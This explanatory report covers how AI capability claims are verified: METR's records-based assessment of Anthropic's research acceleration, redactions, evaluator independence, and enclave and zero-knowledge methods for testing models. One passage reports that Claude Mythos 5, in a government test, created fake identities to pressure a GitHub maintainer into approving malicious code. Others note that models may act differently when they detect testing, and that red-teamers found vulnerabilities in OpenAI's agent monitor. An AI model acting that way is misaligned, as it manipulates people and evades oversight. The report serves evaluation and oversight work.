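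The strongest reply is that some of the tasks a company's researchers give an agent may be impossible. METR picks tasks that people can complete, but researchers at a company may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't reach, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If 15% of the tasks are like this, no model can succeed at more than 85%, so the 80% success rate that an 80% horizon requires is very close to that maximum.

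With u for the share of impossible tasks, h for the 50% horizon on the possible ones and a slope of 1, the success rate on tasks of length t is

P = (1 − u) / (1 + t/h).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours when every task is possible. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to 30 minutes, and at 18% it falls to 12 minutes. At 20% or more, the model has no 80% horizon, however good it is. The 50% horizon falls proportionally much less, to about five hours when 18% of the tasks are impossible.

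Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours, and their 80% horizon was about 12 minutes. If both figures describe similar work, the formula fits them well when 15% of tasks are impossible and the 50% horizon on the rest is 3.3 hours. The 80% horizon on possible tasks would then be about 50 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to eightfold. But nobody outside OpenAI knows the real share of impossible tasks, and a wide mix of easy and hard work at every length could produce the same two figures.

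The two scales may assume different levels of familiarity with a project, which could explain most of the remaining difference. METR times people who are new to a project. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take a person, and if its estimates assume an experienced colleague, they will be much shorter for the same task. The tenfold difference in speed between METR's engineers and its contractors would be enough to close the rest of the gap, although it comes from a small set of tasks and may be unusual.

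The choice of tasks also complicates the trend. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. But OpenAI's researchers were giving agents more complex work over the year, which can lower the overall success rate even when agents improve. Suppose agents succeed at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and 80% of their tasks are easy, so the overall rate is 80%. If they later succeed at 95% and 50%, but only half of their tasks are easy, the overall rate drops to 72.5%. Grouping tasks by length helps, but tasks of the same length can still become harder. In the formula above, if h doubled while the impossible share rose from 15% to 17%, the 80% horizon would grow by only 20%. Researchers may also avoid giving agents work that they expect to fail, which would make the success rate higher than on a random sample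 of the company's tasks.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean a company can delegate several hours of work and expect the model to complete it four times out of five. A task that fails because nobody explained it properly is still a failure for a manager. But the 33-fold gap is poor evidence that benchmarks overstate the models' ability by anything close to that factor. To find out how much they do, someone would have to draw a random sample of delegated tasks, have experts judge which were possible, and time people doing those tasks under METR's conditions. That requires access to the sessions, including the company's code and the researchers' instructions.

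## Evaluators admitted to the company

Company records are much stronger evidence when someone without a stake in the company has read them. METR had access to Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. It examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and by how much. This question differs slightly from how capable the models are, but METR's answer relies heavily on capability scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released.

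### What METR could see

The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR's own list of what it reviewed, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's metrics.

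*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself. Every score for an internal model therefore came from Anthropic's own tests, harness and elicitation. METR could ask staff how they had run a test, but it would have had trouble spotting a mistake they hadn't noticed. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although it gave METR more access than METR had expected.

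One of the most useful records was the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Calculating a trend requires a date for each model, and unreleased models have no launch date. Launch delays can also distort the trend. Suppose staff get two models six months apart and the second scores 15 points higher, a rate of 30 points a year. If the company launches the first model immediately but holds the second back for three months, an outsider using launch dates will calculate a rate of 20 points a year.

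METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence wasn't false, but few readers would have guessed 1.97 from it, and no test of a released model would have revealed the difference.

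METR published a companion piece on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### An estimate of about two

In METR's main measurement, scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

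The interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Brinsa reports that when METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range is the better guide, and at its lower end there is hardly any acceleration.

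Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would cast doubt on the 1.9 estimate, since the ratio falls to about 1.4 if the true earlier rate was a third higher than recorded. Under the second, 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic, because the pooled estimate includes models whose scores overstate their capability.

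According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at public models can argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with the Mythos line, and otherwise rose at the old pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. Brinsa describes METR as taking a weaker position, that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. The two explanations are compatible, and dprkay's redrawn graph showed both a jump and a steeper slope after it.

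METR concluded overall that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because METR is uncertain how progress on such tasks relates to broader real-world capability.

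### Why the cause stayed uncertain

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Company records are a good way to check this, since they show how much compute each training run used and whether the growth rate changed.

The other possible causes are harder to separate because they changed together. Anthropic was hiring, its models were improving, and its staff were using them more. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Both may be right. METR had only one company's history to study, and no comparison company that hired the same way but didn't use Claude. The late-2025 bend is also ambiguous, because Anthropic may have just been through a slow stretch, and a return to normal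 would then look like a speed-up.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voting with emoji estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can write an experiment in ten minutes may still have to wait days for the chips to run it, and staff had no consensus on how much of the company's overall speed-up came from AI.

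METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, this estimate implies that it would be 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and 1.8 times if AI were the only change.

These small differences matter because one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on whether the pace of progress has doubled. As Cotra explains, the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and it also requires that the increase be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

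She may well be right, but METR's figures leave room for doubt on both conditions. METR compared the current pace with a 19-month average, not with the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest rate was 20% above that average, the ratio on AECI falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. If the policy means that AI alone must double the pace, 1.8 is slightly too low. Anthropic could remove the second doubt by saying which reading it intends.

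### Reading a finding whose evidence is withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR disclosed both, writing that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

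These terms protect METR's conclusions better than its evidence. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, so the company could not have made METR change a 2 to a 1.2. It could in principle have redacted the evidence pointing one way and left the rest. METR guards against this by describing, in the table or in the text, every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell where important evidence is missing, but not which way it points.

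That leaves the reader with expert testimony, which is fairly good here because METR published its doubts and internal disagreement along with the headline result. Anthropic also has no clear interest in either a high or a low figure. A high one supports chief executive Dario Amodei's case for slowing AI development and might impress investors, but it also brings the company closer to crossing its own threshold.

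But testimony can replace evidence only when the evidence is easy to interpret. If METR had read a log showing which model staff were using on 1 September, readers would lose little by taking its word. METR says, though, that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Another competent reader might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same material. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

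Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the withheld evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. The withheld evidence seems to have made METR more confident that there was some acceleration, but not much more certain about its size. The public analysis gives a rate of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and after seeing everything METR still wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. These ranges aren't strictly comparable, but the second is nearly as wide as the first.

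The hidden evidence probably matters more for METR's forecast. METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, and forecasts are harder to check than measurements anyway, so outsiders are less able to test this claim than any of METR's other main claims.

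Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible for algorithmic progress, since one sentence can be enough to describe a method for getting more from the same chips. It is less clear how long such information stays sensitive. METR had seen pretraining metrics, and a month after the assessment Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses, including one for a November model. If those figures were among the redactions, they stayed secret for only about four weeks. Evaluators and companies could agree in advance that redactions expire after, say, a year unless the company gives a specific reason. Readers could then check METR's judgement, though only after a delay.

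Redactions on this scale are unusual. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what the published version left out: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of it affected METR's conclusions or tone. In the four-company pilot of early 2026, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report explicitly said so.

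### Checking a company's own argument

METR had much less to work with when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic chose the claims and wrote the case for them, then gave METR additional non-public material. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was not enough to establish it.

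Much of the criticism concerned an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", which made the evidence look slightly more reassuring than it was. An outsider can find this sort of error only with access to the underlying responses. The effect on the statistics would be small in a survey of 16 people, the size of the one in the Opus 4.6 system card. If nobody says yes, the 95% upper limit on the share of all staff who would say yes is 17% with 16 answers and 18% with 15.

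METR's larger objection was that Anthropic had asked only whether the model could fully automate research. AI could speed up research a great deal before it automates all of it, and this could also be dangerous. The autumn assessment addressed that possibility.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of information that emerged after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That absence is reasonable evidence after a few months of wide public use. An evaluator assessing an internal model has no such evidence, because the public isn't using the model.

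A review of this kind also does not assess what the company left out of its report. The February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but it relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Unlike a redaction, an omission leaves no visible gap, so a rule that covers only redactions would reward companies for putting less evidence in their reports.

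Written answers have a similar weakness, because the evaluator has to trust them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's replies to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its GPT-5 measurements weren't misleading. METR couldn't check every reply, but a specific written answer is still useful because, if it later turns out to be false, there is a record that the company was asked.

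Evaluators can have little time even when the company gives them complete documents. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on 12 March, nine days after Anthropic supplied an unredacted version of the report. That is enough time to find gaps in an argument, but not to rerun many of the experiments behind it.

### Government testing before release

Government testers usually get access to the model itself rather than the company's papers. In late 2024 the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart (both then called AI Safety Institutes) jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institutes chose their own tests, on subjects such as biology, cyberattacks and software development, and published the results themselves. The companies took part voluntarily, and the institutes cautioned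 that their time and resources had been limited.

Someone who runs a model can discover things that nobody thought to record. Bot Mutiny reports, from Anthropic's account, that in one of the AI Security Institute's tests Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real maintainer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. METR could not have seen such an episode in a table of benchmark scores. Running a model can still give misleading results, because the model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

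Governments can also keep more secret than METR can. The American process for benchmarking advanced models, due in August 2026, is classified. Officials may learn a great deal from it, but the public could learn less than METR was able to publish about Anthropic.

| Exercise | What the evaluators could use | Time | Who chose the tests or questions | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
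| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Internal records and interviews | 11 weeks | METR, but Anthropic could decline requests | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
| METR's review of the February 2026 report | The report and extra non-public material | About three months at most | Anthropic chose the claims and METR the criticisms | METR |
| METR's four-company pilot | Internal models and their reasoning | A four-week window | METR | METR, subject to the companies' redactions |
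| British and American institutes, 2024 | Models before release | Limited | The institutes | The institutes |

### How much further evaluators should go

No evaluator in these exercises had all the access it would want. METR had Anthropic's records in the autumn but didn't run the unreleased models, while the government testers ran models without knowing whether the company had a stronger one. An evaluator who could both see the records and run the models could choose an internal model from the company's own list, rerun a sample of the benchmarks behind its AECI score, and check whether the results match. Rerunning even 20 of the 212 benchmarks would probably expose a large systematic error. Apollo Research and Charnock and colleagues go further and argue for access to a model's internals.

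Anthropic accepts much of this case. It says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. It also says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see this information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

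Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that this is premature. An auditor checks a claim against an agreed standard, but there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. If the evidence stays private, she argues, the field can't develop such standards, because outsiders have only opaque judgements to go on. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, says in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

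Private access is enough to establish plain facts, such as which models exist, when staff began using them and whether a published score matches the internal one, but it is a poor basis for contested inferences, such as how much acceleration AI has caused. Deeper access would have helped METR with those too, but it would not have helped readers who can't see what METR saw.

Developers have some reason to fear theft. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that has worked inside four competing companies is an attractive target because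 one break-in might yield secrets from all of them.

The strength of this objection depends on what the evaluator holds. Stolen weights would give a thief the whole model, but METR's autumn assessment didn't need the weights. Records and interviews mostly put ideas at risk, which can leak through conversation as well as hacking. The six METR staff at Anthropic use company equipment in company offices, which should reduce the risk of theft but may also make it easier for the company to see what they are looking at. Secure hardware is another way to test a model without handing it over.

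### Who pays and who can end the access

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it did accept free tokens (free use of Anthropic's models) and spent most of them on analysing the data. METR says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and tokens. Its main funding comes from other sources. METR's *Updates* announce about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, enough that it doesn't have to please a client to pay its staff.

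Relying on a company for access is a greater dependency than relying on it for fees. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An accounting firm that offends a client loses a fee, but METR could lose the evidence it needs to do its work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR could tell the public that this had happened but couldn't carry out the check.

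Personal ties are another concern. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The conflict was disclosed, but few people can do this work, and the companies being evaluated want to hire them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

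SE Gyges's answer to the title question is no, because METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The assessment came out seven weeks after the piece and is some evidence against the strongest form of this argument. In it, METR publicly faulted Anthropic's wording, complained about the redactions and said that the company might have crossed its own threshold. An evaluator that was merely friendly to the company would not have done all that. But SE Gyges is right about authority. When Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access", he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, though a bank can't remove its supervisor for asking unwelcome questions.

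Evaluators' access is temporary, even when a visit succeeds. In 2026 a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

Some improvements need only a contract. It could guarantee access for a fixed term, so that the company can't withdraw it after an unfavorable draft, and give evaluators the right to publish a list of the requests the company declined. The company could also give up the choice of when to commission a review. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its management, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

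More than one evaluator could see the same evidence. Anthropic is already working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. If two teams read the same redacted material separately and both estimated that AI caused most of the acceleration, the public would have more reason to believe it, especially if the teams didn't share an office or a social circle. If they disagreed, readers would learn how much the estimate depended on judgement.

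A voluntary arrangement still lasts only as long as the company wants it. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but evaluators can't use a pledge to compel access. A law could give them a right to records and internal models, fund them through a levy on all large developers, and punish leaks severely enough to address the companies' fears. Congress could seek the withheld evidence without a new law. Mowshowitz backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and says that lawmakers should ask for METR's full report. They could read it in private with technical advisers, so that at least one group independent of both Anthropic and METR would know whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

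## Testing a model without seeing it: secure hardware and cryptographic proof

An outside test usually requires one side to hand over something valuable. If the evaluator sends its test to the developer's servers, the developer can record the questions. If the developer sends its weights to the evaluator, someone could steal them. Secure hardware avoids this by running the test in a sealed part of a computer that neither side can look into. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the test itself and proves mathematically that it did so correctly, without revealing the weights, but the developer still sees the questions.

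### A test inside an enclave

An enclave is a part of a computer that the chip isolates from everything else. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what happens inside. The chip can also sign an attestation, a statement of which program the enclave is running, with a key that never leaves the hardware. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test models in enclaves. If both sides also publish hashes in advance, a run has five steps:

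1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, and the evaluator publishes a hash of the test items and the harness. Each side learns only that the other can't switch files later without anyone noticing.
2. The enclave starts from a public software image and generates an encryption key, and the chip signs an attestation covering both. Each side checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the image with the public one. They learn that they are dealing with a genuine enclave running software they can inspect.
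3. The developer encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the evaluator does the same with the test. The enclave decrypts the files and checks them against the hashes. Neither side sees the other's files, and the machine's owner sees only encrypted data.
4. The enclave runs the harness on the model, in a sandbox that stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the system. Nobody sees the questions or the answers.
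5. The enclave releases a single score, and the chip signs an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the weights, items and harness. Everyone learns the score. The developer still doesn't know the questions, and the evaluator still doesn't know the weights.

Releasing only a score keeps a hostile test program from leaking the model's weights. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries about nine bits of information, while an eight-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up 32 billion bits.

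It also makes failures hard to diagnose. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts per benchmark. The model scored 51.4% on MMLU, or 57.4% excluding answers the grader couldn't read, which means about one answer in ten was unreadable. An evaluator who received only the first figure would have mistaken a formatting problem for a lack of knowledge. The enclave could safely release a few more counts, such as the number of unreadable answers, crashes and timeouts.

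To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues had to compress it to four bits per parameter. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. The enclave probably did not cause the lower score, since the compressed model got 48.6% and 52.6% in two runs on ordinary processors. The researchers' design lets an enclave do the compressing and attest that the small model came from the large one, but this does not show that the two are equally capable.

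The prototype was also slow, because these enclaves run on general-purpose processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. If each of the 500 answers were 200 tokens long, the enclave would need 15 hours and the GPU about eight minutes. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, which is 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.)

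### Larger models and internal signals

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) described enclaves as the most promising way to protect a developer's files, but said it was unknown whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. Enclaves can now handle models of that size because some GPUs have their own secure mode. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, took the measurements on a platform from Tinfoil. Tinfoil published the post and sells this technology, so it has an interest in a good result.

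To get more than a score, Pour Demain used vllm-lens, a tool from the AI Security Institute that copies out a model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes while processing text. The secure mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with vllm-lens attached.

These percentages compare protected and unprotected runs with the same settings, so they leave out the slowdown from the tool itself. In one set of timings, a job took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds (3.5 times as long) when the tool looked inside the model, and 2.168 seconds (4.9 times as long) with the secure mode on as well. The job slows down mainly because a GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token, and the tool's code can't run during a replay. The computer has to send each instruction separately instead, and the secure mode adds encryption to every exchange. McCann-Sayles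 and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid some of this slowdown.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out a fuller architecture. The weights stay in secure hardware, the evaluator requests particular internal signals through a standard interface, and a controlled exit limits what leaves the machine. The hardware is ready for production, according to the paper, but the interface for evaluators is a design that has not yet been built or tested.

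The controlled exit matters much more here than in a test that releases only a score. If a layer is purely linear and has 5,000 inputs, an evaluator could calculate all of its weights from the exact inputs and outputs for 5,000 suitable examples. The exit therefore has to limit how many activations leave, or release only summaries of them. Tinfoil's post reports the system's speed but doesn't report how well it would resist an evaluator trying to extract the weights.

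### How the hardware guarantee can fail

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's software. Researchers have found several kinds of attack on enclaves. Some reveal secrets through indirect signals such as timing or power use. In others, the machine's operator disrupts the enclave or manipulates how it addresses memory. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws, and evaluators can then refuse attestations from vulnerable versions. But if someone discovers a flaw in 2027 that already existed in 2026, attestations from 2026 become less convincing.

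Physical attacks are a bigger concern for capability tests than for most uses of enclaves. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's documentation for its H100 GPU excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the secure mode covers. If the test runs in the developer's own data centre, the developer has both a motive to tamper with the hardware and the best opportunity to do it. If it runs at the evaluator's premises, the developer has to worry about theft. The obvious compromise is to use a host that neither side controls.

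Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a run on hardware from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust, but they acknowledge that this makes leaks more likely. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each of two platforms, the chance of forging matching results on both is 0.25%, but the chance of stealing the weights from at least one is almost 10%. A developer and an evaluator could reasonably disagree about whether the protection against forgery justifies the added risk of theft.

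An attestation also doesn't show that the attested program is safe, so someone still has to read the code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. The routing service OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only in secure hardware. Three providers are a small sample, and the episode doesn't show that anyone broke into an enclave, since a secret can leak before it reaches the enclave or through a flaw in the program inside.

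### Proving a score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on trusting a chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses one to prove that a model with secret weights gave particular answers to a set of test questions. The method has four stages.

The first is commitment, in which the developer publishes a hash of the weights. Outsiders learn nothing about the weights, but they can tell if the developer later uses different ones.

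In the second stage, software turns the model's computation into a circuit, a long list of simple arithmetic relations that all hold only if every step is correct. For a unit that multiplies the inputs 2 and 5 by the weights 3 and 4 and adds the results, the relations are 2 × 3 = 6, 5 × 4 = 20 and 6 + 20 = 26. In this system, the circuit reveals the model's general architecture.

The developer then runs the model on the test questions and produces a proof for each answer. The proof shows that the developer has weights that match the hash and satisfy every relation. Here the developer learns the questions because it runs the model itself.

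In the last stage, verification, anyone can use a small public key to check the proofs without seeing the weights. The checker sees the model's answers, or only the final score if the developer adds a proof that covers the grading.

The evaluator can use the questions only once, because the developer sees them. The developer has to commit to its weights before the evaluator reveals the test, or it could train the model on the questions first. Before the developer commits, the evaluator should publish a hash of the test, so that nobody can accuse the evaluator of choosing questions to suit the model. The proof shows that the answers came from the model and not from the developer's staff.

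### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

In 2024 this was practical only for tiny models. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. Proving one inference, which produces a single token, took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. Proving 1,000 tokens one after another would have taken 32 days.

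A later system called zkLLM handled much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured its time at 388 seconds for one inference with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, says it can handle models of up to 13 billion parameters.

Two systems published in November 2026 are far faster. Solberg's system, also called Sable, proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Anthropic developed the other, FlashProve, with academic and industry collaborators and described it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. The only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can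 prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). FlashProve would take about nine seconds for the same number, although the two systems may have used different hardware.

Maverick is the largest of these models by total parameters. But Qwen2.5-32B uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token, which is more than Maverick uses, so Sable proved the larger computation per token.

| Method | Model | Hardware | Speed or extra cost |
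|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | General-purpose processor | 1.84 tokens a second, 48 times the cost on a GPU |
| Secure GPUs (Tinfoil and Pour Demain) | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Eight H200s | 6.7% slower, or 33.4% with activations exposed |
| Proof without zero knowledge (Sable) | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 tokens a second, 41 to 50 times normal computing time |
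| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters | One H100 | 110 tokens a second, 72 to 94 times normal GPU time |

If an evaluation normally costs $1,000 in computing, secure GPUs would raise the total to about $1,067 at the rate for GLM-5.1, while FlashProve would raise it to between $72,000 and $94,000. A proof would still cost little for a short test, since a multiple-choice test with 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take FlashProve about 78 minutes on one H100.

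FlashProve suits multiple-choice questions because by default it checks only one token in each 1,024-token window, the next token to which the model assigns the highest probability. If the model answers with a single letter, that token is the whole answer. Solberg explains that an optional setting for longer replies checks every token against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply, so a developer that wanted a low score could get one by stopping the model before it reached the answer.

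Sable covers every generated token, the rule for stopping, and random choices based on a number that the developer doesn't control. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so it is meant for open-weight models. Neither system offers both Sable's coverage and FlashProve's secrecy, which an evaluator would want when testing long answers from a closed model.

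Both systems also prove an integer version of the model. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. On text samples from WikiText-2, a standard dataset, the most likely next token in FlashProve's integer version differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. The effect on benchmark scores can be much smaller. For two Qwen3 models, Solberg found differences of at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU. Differences of that size are acceptable in a rough measure of capability, but they could matter when two leading models are a point apart.

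The startup Attestable claims to keep floating-point numbers for everything except matrix multiplications, and reports 53 tokens a second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100. According to noze, as of 12 August 2026 the company had not named its proof system or published anything outsiders could rerun, so its figures deserve less weight than Sable's or FlashProve's.

Cryptographic proofs still require some trust in software. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and working code, and that Anthropic doesn't promise that the three match. FlashProve includes a slow second verifier written in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. Because the code is public, anyone can look for remaining mistakes, which is harder to do with a commercial chip.

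Neither system can handle agentic tests yet. METR needs about 1,000 runs to measure a time horizon. If each run used a million tokens, FlashProve would need about 105 days on one H100, or roughly a day on 100 of them, which a large developer could afford. Context length is the bigger obstacle. FlashProve works on windows of 1,024 tokens and Solberg's longest proof covered 16,384, but a long task can require a model to keep track of far more.

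Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out another gap in existing zero-knowledge systems for language models, which prove only a single inference and not the tool calls around it. A provider could run the right model but feed it false results from a terminal. Evaluators could prevent this by running the tools themselves or, with secure hardware, by putting the harness and tools inside the enclave.

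### Checking that the served model is the tested one

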